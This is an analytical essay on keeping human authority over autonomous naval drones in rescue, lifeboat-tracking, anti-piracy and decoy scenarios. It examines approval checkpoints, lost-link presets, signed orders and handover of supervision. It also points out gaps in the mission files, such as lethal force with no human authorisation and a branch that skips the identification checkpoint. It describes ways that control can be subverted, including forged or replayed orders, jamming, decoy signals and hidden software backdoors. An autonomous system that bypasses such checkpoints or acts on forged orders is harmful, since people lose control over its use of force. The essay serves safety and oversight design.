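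The crew can also help by giving the drone information. The August 2019 diagram takes the side from which the sailor fell ("Port/Stbd/Unknown") as an input, and the most useful information a witness can provide is that side and a position. In wartime, though, the captain may have good reason to require approval for a launch, since it could reveal the ship.

### Standing off, taking control and recalling the drone

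A drone that has found the sailor can get in the rescuers' way. Its rotors blow spray, and a helicopter crew may refuse to approach while it is there. Because waiting is dangerous and backing away is easy to reverse, the drone should retreat automatically when a rescue craft comes within a set distance. The operator's order to stand off should also take effect at once, without any check by the drone's software.

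A "stand off" order has to specify the distance and height the drone moves to, and the drone should keep the sailor in view. If the drone leaves instead, the rescuers lose their best view of the sailor just as they arrive. The August 2019 diagram includes such a step, "Safety stand off, monitor recovery". The AVCL file has no such goal, so the drone's lower-level software would have to handle standing off as part of tracking.

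Manual control is for situations that nobody planned for. An operator might fly the drone lower to see whether the sailor is conscious. Brutzman and colleagues suggest in a briefing that the operator could also talk to the sailor through a loudspeaker or signal with a beacon light. No approval is needed because the person with the authority is already the one acting.

The difficulty comes when the operator hands back control, because the automaton that steps through the mission is still waiting for the outcome of the current goal, and the operator may have flown the drone somewhere quite different. It would be sensible for the operator to report success, failure or exception when handing back control, or tell the drone to resume the same goal. If the operator releases the controls without doing either, the drone should hover and return to tracking rather than continue with the last command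 it received.

Recall is the riskiest of the three. If an operator recalls a drone by mistake, it is 900 metres away after a minute and needs another minute to get back, so nobody watches the sailor for two minutes. Making the operator confirm a recall is worthwhile if nobody has yet reported the sailor safe. The order to stand off clears the air for a helicopter faster than a recall does, so the extra second or two for confirmation should not be dangerous.

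Most drones also recall themselves when the battery runs low. Agrawal and colleagues describe an exception for drones that can float, which came out of discussions with the US Navy. If such a drone has found someone and no other drone or rescue unit is nearby, the system turns off the automatic return. The drone stays until its battery is empty, then lands in the water and serves as a beacon. An operator can switch the return back on, for instance if a boat is close and the ship needs the drone for something else. This reverses the default in the AVCL file, where the NPS drone leaves if the operator says nothing.

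Brutzman and colleagues hold that human direction overrides the mission's decision logic, but in the 2020 report they leave the precise AVCL definitions of this and other stopping conditions to future work.

### When the drone loses sight of the sailor

In the AVCL file, a drone that loses the sailor goes home. In the August 2019 diagram, it reports the problem and awaits instruction, which gives the operator a say but lets the sailor drift further while the drone waits. Suppose the sailor could be drifting in any direction at up to half a metre a second. After one minute the sailor is within 30 metres of the last known position, and after five minutes within 150 metres. The area to search has grown 25-fold, from about 2,800 to about 71,000 square metres.

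On the Naval Postgraduate School project page, the first question for designing a new mission is how people do the same task today. A lookout who loses sight of a swimmer calls out and keeps looking. The drone should likewise ask for help while it starts a new search around the last sighting, and should keep searching if no answer comes. The operator may well know more than the drone at this point, because the boat's crew or someone on deck may still be able to see the sailor. The operator can then send the drone a better position.

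In the file, this would mean changing one branch so that a failure in goal 4 leads to goal 3. The change would create a loop, since the drone could find and lose the sailor repeatedly, which may be why the group avoided it. A limit of three or four returns to the search would keep the number of runs finite.

### Declaring the sailor safe

Goal 4 is titled "Track Sailor afloat until safe", but the file doesn't define "safe" or name the person who decides. The goal's task is to monitor transmissions, but a sailor without a radio or beacon doesn't transmit.

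A drone can tell that a boat has stopped beside someone, but it can't easily tell whether the person is aboard and breathing, or whether the crew have picked up the right person. The boat's crew know all this. Waiting for their report uses some battery, whereas leaving too early could lead to a death. All four considerations therefore favour requiring an approval. The drone may leave only after the crew report that they have the sailor and the operator passes this on. If it hears nothing, it stays, at least while its power lasts. Under the 2020 report, the drone may also leave if another vehicle relieves it.

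### Leaving one casualty for another

Choices are harder when two people's interests conflict. Suppose the drone is watching a sailor in a life jacket who waves back at it, and a boat is four minutes away. A lookout then reports a second person in the water, 600 metres away and without a life jacket. The drone could reach that person in 40 seconds, but should it leave the sailor?

Suppose staying improves the first sailor's chance of survival by 10 percentage points, and going would improve the second person's by 30. Going does more good if the second person is certainly there, but lookouts make mistakes. If q is the chance that the report is right, going does more good only if 0.30 × q is greater than 0.10, so q has to be more than one in three. The drone has no way to estimate q, but the ship's crew can do so by taking a headcount to see whether anyone else is missing.

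How easily the drone could find the first sailor again also matters. Angelis and Boukas use drift figures in which a wind of 10 metres a second pushes a person through the water at about 0.19 metres a second. If the drone drops a dye marker before it leaves, the dye moves with the water, and after four minutes the sailor will be roughly 46 metres downwind of it, which is a short distance to search. Without a marker, and with an unknown current, the sailor might be much harder to find.

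This calls for an approval, and the request should go to the commander if he or she can answer quickly, partly because of the headcount and partly because survival odds may not be enough to decide the question. Some commanders would refuse to leave a person who has already seen help arrive, even for a better chance of saving somebody else, and that refusal is not an error for a drone to correct.

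The drone should stay where it is while it waits for an answer. If the headcount has confirmed that the second person is missing and the commander is too busy to reply, waiting delays help for the person in greater danger. A commander who finds that unacceptable can decide in advance that the drone should go to a confirmed second casualty whenever the first has a life jacket and responds to the drone. The drone can then act without asking because the commander has already made the decision.

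The published order can't express any of this. Goal 4 leads only to goal 5, so the operator would have to take manual control or send a new order. But the mission allows several drones at once, and launching another would often be best.

Some of these choices don't need the commander. In the river rescues that Agrawal and colleagues describe, a drone that has found someone decides whether to have a second drone bring a float by comparing the rescue boat's expected arrival with the time a delivery would take. People on the boat can correct the arrival time, and someone watching the video may notice that the victim is unconscious and couldn't grasp a float, or is sitting safely on a rock. A mistaken delivery does little harm, so the drone can send the float and people can cancel it.

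### Too many requests, and too little information

Requiring an approval wherever something could go wrong could slow the rescue. If the drone had to ask before it began the search, before each change of pattern and before it inspected each floating object, ten requests at 15 seconds each would take two and a half minutes. The operator would spend that time reading requests instead of watching the picture, where they are most likely to notice something the drone has missed. There is also a good deal of evidence on the separate question of whether people keep reading such requests carefully.

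Approvals also fail if the operator has no information to judge by. The AVCL file requires the drone to report when it starts and finishes the launch, at intervals in between, and whenever its status changes. It doesn't require these reports during the search or the tracking, when an operator would need them most. Agrawal and colleagues want a drone to be able to give the reason for each decision and the information behind it. A request to leave the sailor would then include at least the latest picture, the minutes of battery left, the boat's expected arrival time, and what the drone will do if nobody answers.

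How information is shown to the operator also matters. The launch goal in the file includes a test position, and a comment beside it gives the longitude as nearly 122 degrees west, which matches Monterey. But the number the drone would read has no minus sign, so by the usual convention it means east and puts the sailor off the coast of China. An operator could approve "Go directly to best known location" many times without noticing the mistake, but would see it at once on a map.

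### Two people with authority

In the river-rescue system, a drone commander supervises the drones and an incident commander directs the whole rescue. The drone commander confirms that a drone should keep tracking, then tells the incident commander, who confirms the sighting and sends the boat. This works while the commanders agree. If one recalls the drone to save its battery and the other orders it to stay, the drone needs a rule for whom to obey. Obeying the latest order is a bad rule, because the commanders could send the drone back and forth, each thinking that it had malfunctioned.

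Something similar happened aboard a crewed warship in August 2017, when the captain of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* ordered speed control moved to a second station on the bridge, the lee helm. A sailor unintentionally moved steering control as well, according to Baird Maritime's *NTSB identifies insufficient training, lack of oversight in McCain collision*. The mistake was possible because the crew were running the system in a backup mode that removed a safeguard against accidental transfers. The helmsman believed the steering had failed, although it was working the whole time.

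In the confusion, control of the steering moved between stations several more times. When the station at the stern took over, the rudder swung hard to the left, which made the ship's unintended turn worse. Naval Safety Command's *USS John S McCain Collision* reports that the bridge team failed to notice they were crossing the bow of a tanker, the *Alnic MC*. The ships collided five minutes after the captain's order. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured, according to NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019). Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Steering Casualties* attributes the unintended turn to confusion about "who had control of what".

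Those sailors, apart from the ones at the stern, were within a few steps of one another. An operator on the bridge and a coxswain in a rescue boat have only a radio and their screens. One named person should therefore hold control of the drone at any moment, and every screen should show who it is. Control should pass only when the next person accepts it. The commander can take control at any time, but only through the same visible steps.

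Everyone involved in the rescue should be able to give the drone one order, "stand off and keep watching", because the person who sees a danger first may not be the one in control. The order should not be "stop", as it would be for many machines, because a mistaken stop could leave the sailor alone.

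## Keeping authority when communications fail or cannot be trusted

An operator can correct a drone within seconds when a sailor falls overboard, but may not be able to reach it at all when it is beyond the horizon. Brutzman and colleagues still expect naval officers to keep supervisory control of potentially lethal robots "even if direct communications might be lost". Much the same requirement applies to the lifesaving vehicle in "Lifeboat Tracking", the second rescue mission from the Naval Postgraduate School (NPS) group. The commander must decide before launch what the vehicle will do if nobody answers it, and the vehicle needs a way to tell a genuine order from a forged one.

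### Following a lifeboat over the horizon

In the mission set out in *LifeboatTracking.xml* (Brutzman, 2019), a drone flies to a lifeboat's estimated position, searches for it, reports where it is and marks the spot. The drone then repeatedly tracks the lifeboat, stays close, sends a report and checks whether another vehicle has come to relieve it. Most of these goals have a time limit of 100 minutes.

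Because contact may be intermittent, Brutzman and colleagues want the operator to give "advance guidance" on what the drone should do by default. Brutzman and McGhee's diagram marks four occasions for this guidance: lost communications, a lost lifeboat, a time-out and low fuel. The AVCL file has no separate branch for lost contact, so the drone follows the ordinary branches for success, failure and exception.

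| What goes wrong | What the drone does under the AVCL file |
|---|---|
| It can't find the lifeboat | Returns to the estimated position and searches again |
| Its first position report fails | Skips the marker and starts tracking |
| It loses contact while tracking | Keeps tracking, because nobody has told it that relief has come |
| It loses the lifeboat | Goes on to the next goals in the cycle, and may eventually ask for guidance |
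| Nobody answers its request for guidance | Heads for recovery after 100 minutes at most |
| Its fuel runs low | Heads for recovery |

Carrying on without contact is a sensible default, since the people in the lifeboat need the drone whether or not the ship is receiving its signal. Some of the other rows are more worrying.

In the diagram, a drone low on fuel prepares to finish, stays with the lifeboat, and acts as a beacon while its power lasts. The file contains these three goals, but no branch from the rest of the mission leads to them, so low fuel counts as an ordinary exception and sends the drone home. Brutzman restructured the file in August 2023, in the same batch of changes as *HospitalShipEmDecoy1.Opponent.xml* (Brutzman, 2019), but did not change these branches. A commander who approved the diagram would wrongly expect the drone to stay with the survivors when fuel runs low.

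The response to a lost lifeboat is also weak. "Track Lifeboat" has no failure branch, so under the group's default rule the drone moves to the same next goal whether it succeeds or fails. The Naval Postgraduate School's conversion of the order into logical statements confirms this. A drone that has lost the lifeboat moves on to "Maintain proximity", although it no longer knows where the lifeboat is, and then to its periodic report. If each of these goals runs to its time limit, five hours pass before the drone reaches the one goal whose failure makes it ask for guidance. Even then, it may transmit the request only if the ship's radio-silence rules allow it.

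A simpler flaw is that the order skips the marker if the position report fails, which is when nobody else knows where the lifeboat is.

The group displayed the mission in its simulator for the 2020 report. In a briefing that September, listed on the Naval Postgraduate School project site, it said the next steps included field trials and having commanders approve vehicles as "qualified".

### Staying as a beacon or flying home

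Suppose the lifeboat is 72 kilometres from the ship, which is an hour's flight at 20 metres a second, and the drone has fuel for five hours. The drone can spend three hours over the lifeboat if it has to return to the ship, or four if it stays. If it stays, it can then land and transmit as a beacon for perhaps another 12 hours.

A drone that goes home can refuel and come back. If the drone spent half an hour on deck, the lifeboat would be alone for two and a half hours. If the drift is uncertain by 0.3 metres a second in any direction, the lifeboat could by then be anywhere within 2.7 kilometres of its predicted position, an area of about 23 square kilometres. A drone whose camera covers a strip 500 metres wide would need nearly 40 minutes to search all of it.

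The better preset therefore depends on when help is due. If a ship will arrive within 16 hours of the drone, the drone can stay for the whole wait. If the nearest ship is two days away, repeated visits are more useful than a beacon that goes silent on the first night. Staying also matters less if the lifeboat has its own working beacon.

The decision also depends on whether anyone knows the lifeboat's position. If every report has failed, flying home may be the only way to deliver that position. The drone should first try climbing to send a report, after which it could come back down. At 60 metres it is below the radio horizon of a ship's antenna 20 metres above the water, but at about 170 metres it would have a direct path to the antenna.

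In the published order, the choice can't depend on whether the ship received the position, because the branches don't take into account how earlier goals ended. The commander would need two copies of the tracking cycle, one for a drone whose report the ship has acknowledged and one for a drone that has received no reply.

In the file, the drone can remain with the lifeboat by landing on it, attaching to it or drifting nearby. Landing keeps the two together but brings rotors and a battery close to people who can't move away. If the drone floats free, a difference in drift of 0.1 metres a second separates it from the lifeboat by more than 4 kilometres in 12 hours. The survivors could help to choose, since the mission includes two-way communication with them. The goals "Remain with lifeboat?" and "Beacon?" still have question marks in their titles, and somebody has to decide on both before launch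 if the drone may be out of contact later.

Flying home also requires a valid recovery position. The file's recovery position for the ship is only a placeholder, latitude 0 and longitude 0, in the Atlantic off West Africa. Even a real position would go out of date, because a ship making 15 knots covers nearly 140 kilometres in five hours. The order therefore needs to include a meeting place and time, and the ship has to be there.

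### What civil drones do when the link fails

Many consumer drones have a preset response to a lost link. When the signal drops, a typical model climbs to a height its owner chose, flies back to its take-off point and lands. Some models let the owner choose hovering or an immediate landing instead.

The law mostly regulates the outcome of a lost link. European Union product rules for several classes of small drone require a reliable and predictable way to recover the link or, if that fails, to end the flight in a way that reduces the danger to people in the air and on the ground. In the United States, the pilot of a small drone must check the control link before take-off and ensure that the aircraft will pose no undue hazard if they lose control of it. Uncrewed aircraft that carry a transponder can transmit the code 7400 to tell American air traffic controllers that the pilot has lost the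 link.

These rules protect other aircraft and the people below. They don't cover cases where someone may be depending on the drone to stay, so a commander who copied the usual return-to-home setting would be choosing, perhaps without noticing, to leave the survivors.

But a rescue drone can be predictable without flying home. Its operator can tell the rescue coordinators beforehand that, if the link fails, the drone will circle the lifeboat at 60 metres for up to four hours and then land on the water. A helicopter crew can plan around that as easily as around a flight home.

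### When a preset goes stale

A preset can still count as human control under the philosophers' tracking and tracing conditions. But tracking requires the vehicle to respond to the relevant facts, and it can fail to do so while out of contact.

Suppose a commander chooses "stay as a beacon" at eight in the morning because a tanker is due by noon. The link fails at nine, and at ten the tanker turns away to another emergency. The drone is still following the commander's preset, but the reason for it no longer applies and the drone cannot detect this.

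A preset can go stale if it depends on facts that change, such as the weather, a ship's position or who is in command. An instruction to keep clear of helicopters doesn't depend on such facts, so it is as good after ten hours as after one.

Commanders can reduce the problem by writing their assumptions into the order in a form the drone can check. Instead of "stay", the preset could be "stay until one o'clock, and if no vessel has come within 5 kilometres by then, climb and call any ship in range". The Naval Postgraduate School group includes a similar limit, a clearance to enter a particular area for a given period, among its examples of civil constraints.

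What a vehicle should do when a preset expires depends on the preset. It can leave the area when a clearance expires. But if a drone's instruction to watch over survivors expires, leaving them is no safer than before, so the drone should keep watch while it tries again to reach someone with authority.

Time-outs on single goals aren't enough, because the lifeboat drone starts new goals each time it repeats the tracking cycle. *Tracking on surface.xml*, a mission script from the ocean research institute MBARI, includes a maximum duration for the whole mission. A similar limit on the lifeboat mission would set the time after which the ship treats a silent drone as lost and sends another. A drone that regains contact should report which presets it has used, so that the operator can decide whether they still apply.

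### Advance control directives

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt proposes a formal document for decisions like these, the "advance control directive". It is modeled on the advance care directive, which emerged in the 1970s to let patients refuse treatments such as tube feeding or resuscitation in case they later became unable to speak for themselves. In both documents, a person decides in advance what others will do when lives may be at stake.

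A commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and experienced operators, after rehearsing the mission in simulation. It would describe the vehicle, the conditions it can work in, the missions it may carry out, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It would also specify who is responsible for which functions, what happens to a damaged vehicle and what records the vehicle must keep. Devitt lists rules for robots that search tunnels for trapped miners among the less controversial uses.

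Devitt wants commanders to take responsibility for inaction too. For example, an autonomous vessel may be able to help a stranded boat nearby, but doing so could reveal the vessel's position. A commander whose directive doesn't say whether the vessel should help has still affected what happens to the people on the boat.

Medical practice also suggests how to judge whether a directive is valid. A patient who signed after receiving misleading information has not given proper consent, and Devitt argues that a commander who saw only part of the relevant facts can't bear full moral responsibility either. A care directive carries more legal weight if the patient discussed it repeatedly with experts. By these standards, the commander's signature would do little to make the lifeboat order valid if nobody had told the commander that the drone can never reach the low-fuel goals.

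Patients are bad at foreseeing their own last weeks. Devitt cites the physician Sean Morrison's finding that care directives often have no link to the outcomes that matter. A patient's condition changes quickly, and few conversations are detailed enough to cover what eventually happens. A commander has the same difficulty foreseeing a storm, a second lifeboat and a fire aboard the first.

Devitt replies that people can limit a machine to functions they are able to plan for, and that the machine will not depart from what they authorised. The second point is much weaker, because an obedient machine will carry out a wrong plan when a sensible subordinate might notice the mistake. The first is stronger because a lifeboat drone can only circle, report, mark, land or leave. The commander doesn't have to foresee every event, only to choose an action for each broad kind of trouble and a default for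 when none fits. That is manageable for one lifeboat, but it gets harder when the drone finds two drifting apart, because every option may lead to deaths.

The two documents also differ in that patients decide about their own bodies, while commanders decide about other people's lives. Devitt answers that commanders also take a risk, because they may face legal responsibility or moral injury (lasting distress over harm they feel they caused). That risk gives commanders a reason to be careful, but it doesn't give survivors a say in the decision.

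Care directives also guide a surrogate, a trusted person who makes decisions for the patient. A distant drone could have a similar surrogate if another ship were close enough to communicate with it.

### Handing supervision to another ship

Brutzman and colleagues write that transferring supervision of the lifeboat drone to a cooperating vessel mid-mission "appears feasible", but don't work out the steps. The order lets the drone check only whether another vehicle has relieved it. That check covers replacing the drone, but the ship would still need a way to change the drone's supervisor.

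A handover must leave exactly one ship in charge of the drone, even if a link fails partway through. Nobody is in charge if the first ship lets go before the second accepts, and both are if the second starts before the first stops. The drone's own record could determine which ship is in charge. The first ship sends the drone a release that names the second ship, and the second ship sends an acceptance. The drone changes supervisor only when it has both messages, so the first ship stays in charge if the acceptance never arrives. The drone names its current supervisor in every report.

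The second commander also needs to read the order before accepting. The presets still reflect the first commander's plans, including a return to a ship that may now be far away. The second commander should adopt or replace each preset, and is responsible for them from then on.

A commander could even preset the handover, so that the second ship may take over by itself if the first has been silent for an hour. This would help if the first ship sank or had to leave, but an enemy could also take control by jamming the first ship for an hour and then impersonating the second.

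### How a drone knows that an order is genuine

The NPS group wants to protect each message itself, whatever network carries it. Brutzman and colleagues combine four steps:

1. The ship writes the message in a structured format such as AVCL, and software checks that it follows the format's rules.
2. Efficient XML Interchange, a standard method of compression, makes the message smaller. The group reports that it always matches or beats the common zip format, which helps on slow naval links.
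3. The ship signs the message. Its software calculates a short digital fingerprint of the text and uses a private key, which only the ship has, to turn the fingerprint into a signature. The drone checks the signature with a matching public key. If anyone has changed a single digit of a position, the check fails.
4. The ship encrypts the message so that only the drone can read it.

The drone reverses the steps. It decrypts the message, checks the signature, expands the text and checks its structure before acting on it.

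Compression has to come before encryption, because encrypted data looks random and random data hardly shrinks. Signing should also come before encryption, because otherwise an enemy could strip the signature from an intercepted message and attach another. Signing first also means the commander approves the order itself rather than a scrambled version of it.

A message can be compressed before or after it is signed, but the drone must check exactly the same data that the ship signed. Two XML files can contain the same order with different spacing, and compression may discard such details. The signing software therefore first converts the text to a standard layout, called its canonical form.

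A valid signature shows which key was used to sign an order, but not whether the order is current. An enemy who recorded a genuine "return to ship" order yesterday could transmit it again today, so each order also needs a serial number, an expiry time and the name of the vehicle it is for.

A signature also doesn't protect the software that checks it. The group's briefing cites a lecture by Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, who described how a programmer could hide in Unix a secret password that copied itself into every new version. Someone who had tampered with a drone's software in the same way would not need to forge an order to control it.

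The NPS work on combining these steps goes back at least to the master's thesis *Document-Based Message-Centric Security Using XML Authentication and Encryption* (Williams, 2009). In 2019 the group adapted open-source software for signing and encryption and wrote tests for it. In 2020 it described the full combination as "partially demonstrated", and field trials on robots were still to come.

### The message ledger and the "rogue commander"

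The group also proposes a distributed ledger, a shared record of all messages sent and received, with copies on ships, aircraft and ground systems. Distributed ledgers are usually blockchains, in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the entry before it, so changing or deleting an old entry leaves evidence.

The ledger is meant to help investigators if an enemy captures an American vehicle, disables its safeguards and uses it to attack a neutral ship, then blames a rogue robot or a rogue commander. Investigators would find that the original commander never signed the order for the attack. They would also find no gaps in the ship's record of approved missions, so the commander can't have sent the order and then erased it.

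This would help to clear an innocent commander, but it would not prevent the attack, because the captors have already disabled the safeguards. It is also weaker proof than the group suggests, because even a complete ledger shows only the orders that the ship recorded. A commander who had gone rogue could have sent an order by another route. Investigators would also want the vehicle's own log, but the captors may have destroyed it.

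Encryption is more certain to help in this case. The drone can encrypt its recordings with a public key without carrying the private key needed to decrypt them, so its captors can't view them.

A shared ledger also fits poorly with Network Optional Warfare, the strategy of rare and stealthy communication behind the project, because ships have to exchange messages to agree on what the ledger contains. Each ship could instead keep a signed and numbered log for crews to compare when they are next in contact, which would probably provide most of the benefit. The group lists the ledger as future work.

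### When one permission goes missing

Brutzman and colleagues warn that losing a single message, perhaps one that carries a human permission, can invalidate everything the vehicle does afterwards. Suppose message 41 forbids the drone to land on the lifeboat because an injured person is under the only flat surface. Message 42 tells it to remain with the lifeboat when its fuel runs low. If only message 42 arrives, the drone has a genuine order with a valid signature and may carry it out by landing on the injured person.

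The drone could detect the gap from the serial numbers and request message 41. If nobody answered, it would need another preset, such as taking the most cautious option the order allows, which here would be drifting nearby.

A poor link is likely to lose messages. If nine in ten get through, a mission that depends on ten different messages has only a 35 per cent chance of receiving them all. Sending each one twice raises this to about 90 per cent if the losses are independent. Under jamming they usually aren't, since the same interference can block both copies.

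Sending all current permissions and prohibitions in every message would be safer than sending only the latest change. The drone would then need only the most recent message to know what it may do. If its acknowledgement got lost, the operator could resend the message without risking that the drone would carry it out twice.

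## When the same vehicle may also use force

In the third mission from the Naval Postgraduate School (NPS) group, an armed drone has to protect a merchant ship from pirates in small boats who try to seize it. Brutzman (2019) named the drone "RescueDrone" in *PiratesSeizingMerchantDefense.xml*. The order looks adapted from the lifeboat mission, since some of its goals still have the drone meet a lifeboat or track a sailor in the water.

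Much of the work is the same, because the drone has to find the ship, stay near it and report. But this mission can end in killing, so Brutzman and colleagues want the commander to control how fast the confrontation escalates.

### Five human decisions in the pirate mission

The commander has five decisions to make. The last column of the table follows the published AVCL file.

| Decision | What the commander settles | If the answer is no |
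|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm authorities | Whether the drone's permissions and limits are still valid | The drone goes on to decision 2 anyway |
| 2. Confirm identities | Whether the drone has correctly classified nearby vessels as friend, foe, neutral or unknown | It goes back to tracking the merchant ship |
| 3. Permit warnings | Whether to warn the pirates | It goes back to tracking the merchant ship |
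| 4. Authorise force | Whether the drone may attack if the pirates do | The file has no step at which anyone could refuse |
| 5. Renew or withdraw authority | Whether the permission to use force still stands | The drone goes back to decision 1 after a warning shot, but an attack includes no such check |

Decisions 2 and 3 are proper approval points, because a refusal sends the drone back to a task that harms nobody. Decision 1 is weaker because its goal has no failure branch. The Naval Postgraduate School's conversion software printed a warning about the missing branch and then used the success branch in its place, as the group's default rules require.

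The gap at decision 4 is the most serious. According to Brutzman and colleagues, a person must order lethal force before the drone uses it. In Brutzman and McGhee's diagram, authorisation is a condition for starting the counterattack. In the file, the condition appears only in descriptions such as "Use of Lethal Force is authorized", which are there whether or not anyone has authorised it. If the drone classifies the pirates' actions as an attack, it attacks without needing any further approval after the one for the warnings.

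Brutzman (2020), in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems using Formal Mission Ontologies for Undersea Warfare*, lists "soft and strict" checkpoints among the mission's aims. Presumably the drone waits for an answer at a strict checkpoint and carries on at a soft one unless somebody steps in. The file contains a goal that serves as a soft checkpoint for the attack, but the drone never reaches it because no branch leads there. If it did, people watching could interrupt or override the attack. If no guidance arrived within 100 minutes, the goal would fail and the drone would resume attacking. A soft checkpoint would be a poor way to renew permission to kill, because the drone could keep attacking after losing contact with the person who gave permission.

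### Why permission to warn is separate

A warning can do harm by itself. The file lists the risk that it "May provoke pirate response", and pirates who have already boarded may be holding the crew. A commander might therefore prefer to keep the drone quiet until a warship arrives. Another commander might be ready to warn a boat long before knowing enough to attack it. If one permission covered both warning and attacking, the second commander would have to either withhold the warning or authorise an attack as well.

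It is often hard to tell who is in a boat, and their response to a warning is also evidence. World Politics Review's *War is Boring* describes how the destroyer USS *Donald Cook*, on a counter-piracy patrol in the Gulf of Aden, came across a fishing dhow with what looked like grappling hooks on its railings. Pirates use such hooks to board ships, but finding them on a fishing boat is only weak evidence of piracy.

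Suppose a boat like this is equally likely to carry pirates or fishermen. If 90 per cent of fishermen turn away when warned but only 30 per cent of pirates do, a boat that keeps coming has a 0.35 ÷ 0.40, or about 88 per cent, chance of carrying pirates. If only half of the fishermen turn away, because the rest don't hear or understand the warning, the chance falls to 0.35 ÷ 0.60, or about 58 per cent. This is a good reason to send the warning by loudspeaker, light, siren, smoke and radio, as the order requires.

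The law also treats warning and attacking as separate steps. In the 1999 *Saiga* case, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea described the normal practice for stopping a ship. A patrol vessel first signals the ship to stop and may then fire across its bows. It may use force against the ship only as a last resort, and even then it must give a warning.

One goal in the file is titled "Fire Warning Shot" but contains the task "Attack pirate boats", so a drone that acted on the task would attack the people it was supposed to warn.

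### The hospital ship that looks hostile

In the fourth mission, an opponent secretly puts transmitters on a hospital ship to imitate a warship's signals, hoping that the armed drones guarding the harbour will attack it. The NPS group compares two designs for those drones.

In the first design, someone sets a threshold for signal strength and switches the drones on. When a signal exceeds the threshold, the drones immediately move towards its source and attack. This is the sense-decide-act loop of classical robotics, in which a sensor gives a reading, a rule selects a response and the machine carries it out. The loop works well for holding a drone level in the wind, where the reading is all that matters, but signal strength does not show what kind of ship is transmitting, which is the most important fact here. People set the parameters in advance but have no say in the particular attack, which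 is the arrangement Article 36 objected to.

The second design follows the observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop, which US Air Force colonel John Boyd developed to describe decisions in combat. The drones observe the same signal and move towards it. In the "orient" step, they compare the signal with other evidence, classify every relevant vessel and take account of the rules of engagement. A person then confirms or refuses the counterattack. If the person refuses, the drones hold fire, alert the other defenders and search for intruders.

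The restraint in the second design comes from a second kind of evidence and from a person who can refuse, not from Boyd's loop. Boyd was largely interested in how to outpace an opponent, and a machine could go through all four steps without human involvement. The group adds the evidence and the person's veto at the same time, so its comparison can't show how much each contributes. A drone that recognised a white hull with red crosses might hold its fire even without a person's decision.

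The group calls the first design's mistaken attack a war crime, which is probably too simple. An honest mistake usually isn't one, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, although some courts have accepted recklessness. But a commander who knew the drones would attack on signal strength alone would struggle to show that they had taken the precautions the law of war requires.

The published order for the second design, which should demonstrate ethical control, doesn't match the diagram (Brutzman 2020, *HospitalShipEmDecoy3.Defender.EthicalControlOODA.xml*). The order's goal "Move to Threat" leads straight to the attack, so the drones skip the identification step and the human checkpoint and behave as they would in the design that reacts at once. In the Naval Postgraduate School's executable version, they go on to the attack even if they fail to reach the threat.

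The project's test didn't catch this fault. The Naval Postgraduate School ran every possible path through both orders and found 93 paths in each, with no infinite loops. The faulty branch was still there when the school converted the file again in September 2021 or later. If that one branch led to identification instead, the drones would reach the identification step and the checkpoint.

### Whether restraint improves defence

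The Naval Postgraduate School sums up its position on its project page as "Ethical Control leads to better warfighting". In the hospital-ship mission, the main illustration, drones that react at once hit the wrong ship while the real attackers escape, but drones that have to ask first are free to look for the attackers. Brutzman and McGhee even write in their diagram that the constraints "accelerate" the defence.

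The scenario can't establish this, because Brutzman and colleagues built it to make the point. They write that they crafted the missions narrowly, to illustrate and test particular features of their method. The signal in this mission is always false. A fair test would also include genuine attacks, in which the drones that wait lose time.

Suppose one alarm in five is a decoy, a mistaken attack kills 50 people, and the person at the checkpoint catches half of the mistakes. Asking that person first saves an average of 0.2 × 0.5 × 50 = 5 lives per alarm. The other four alarms in five are genuine, and if the delay causes more than about six deaths in each of those, reacting at once saves more lives. So the claim is true for some harbours and some threats, and the numbers needed to settle it are hard to obtain.

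The best argument for the group's view is that opponents adapt. If they learn that a fleet's drones attack any strong signal, they can use decoys as a cheap weapon, and a larger share of alarms will be false. But they can also adapt to a human checkpoint by jamming the link or deceiving the human.

People can be deceived. Brutzman and colleagues cite the attack on the destroyer USS *Cole* in Yemen in October 2000, when al-Qaeda brought explosives alongside in a small boat that looked harmless. Seventeen sailors died. They add that the rules of engagement hindered the crew's response. This is an odd example for a report that argues for restraint, because the crew's mistake was to do too little, and people on deck were looking at the boat.

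People also make the opposite mistake. In July 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. They had tried to identify the aircraft and had sent warnings, and the captain authorised the shot. Under pressure, some of the crew believed the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's system showed it climbing. A checkpoint helps only if the person there has evidence that the opponent hasn't faked and enough time to examine it. For the hospital ship, a camera picture or a radio call to its crew would be more useful than a second reading of the same signal.

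### When there is no time to ask

The main objection to requiring human approval is that people can die while waiting for it. A boat doing 30 knots covers 2 kilometres in a little over two minutes, so an approval that takes 30 seconds uses nearly a quarter of the time available. Missiles leave even less time. American policy already allows for this by exempting from senior review supervised systems that defend a ship against missiles.

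One reply is that the commander can make most of the decisions early. Pirates may chase a merchant ship for some time before they attack, and during the chase the commander can confirm authorities, settle identities and permit warnings. When the attack comes, the commander has only one short question left to answer. The drone can also do anything harmless without asking, such as sounding a siren, alerting the ship or moving closer. If the drone needs a minute to reach the scene, the commander can take 30 seconds to give approval while it is on the way without delaying it.

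An uncrewed vehicle can also take risks without endangering a crew of its own. In the pirate order, the drone passes within range of small arms to photograph the boats. A sailor sent to do the same might fire first out of fear and could claim self-defence, but nobody needs to kill anyone to save a drone. This argument is weaker when the merchant crew are in danger, because holding fire puts their lives at risk.

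When there is no time for any of this, Brutzman and colleagues allow people to authorise force "either in real-time or in advance". The commander can write the rules of engagement into the order as preset authorities, safe zones and periods of permission. For example, the order might let the drone use force against three boats the commander has confirmed as hostile, within 2 kilometres of the merchant ship, until a set time.

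The limits on place and time should depend on what the commander knows. Suppose the commander has identified every vessel within 10 kilometres of the merchant ship, and no other vessel can travel faster than 10 metres a second. An unidentified vessel would then need at least 8,000 ÷ 10 = 800 seconds to come within 2 kilometres of the ship. A permission limited to that 2-kilometre radius and to 13 minutes can therefore apply only to vessels the commander has already considered. If the permission lasted an hour, a fishing boat that nobody had looked at could be alongside the ship before it expired.

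Limits on place and time would not have saved the hospital ship, because it was in the harbour during the attack and gave off the signal the drones were looking for. Protecting it required a limit on targets, such as a ban on attacking anything near a protected ship or anything the drones had identified by its signals alone. A vessel's conduct can also change within the 13 minutes, for instance if the pirates surrender, so the drone still needs a way to detect that its permission no longer applies.

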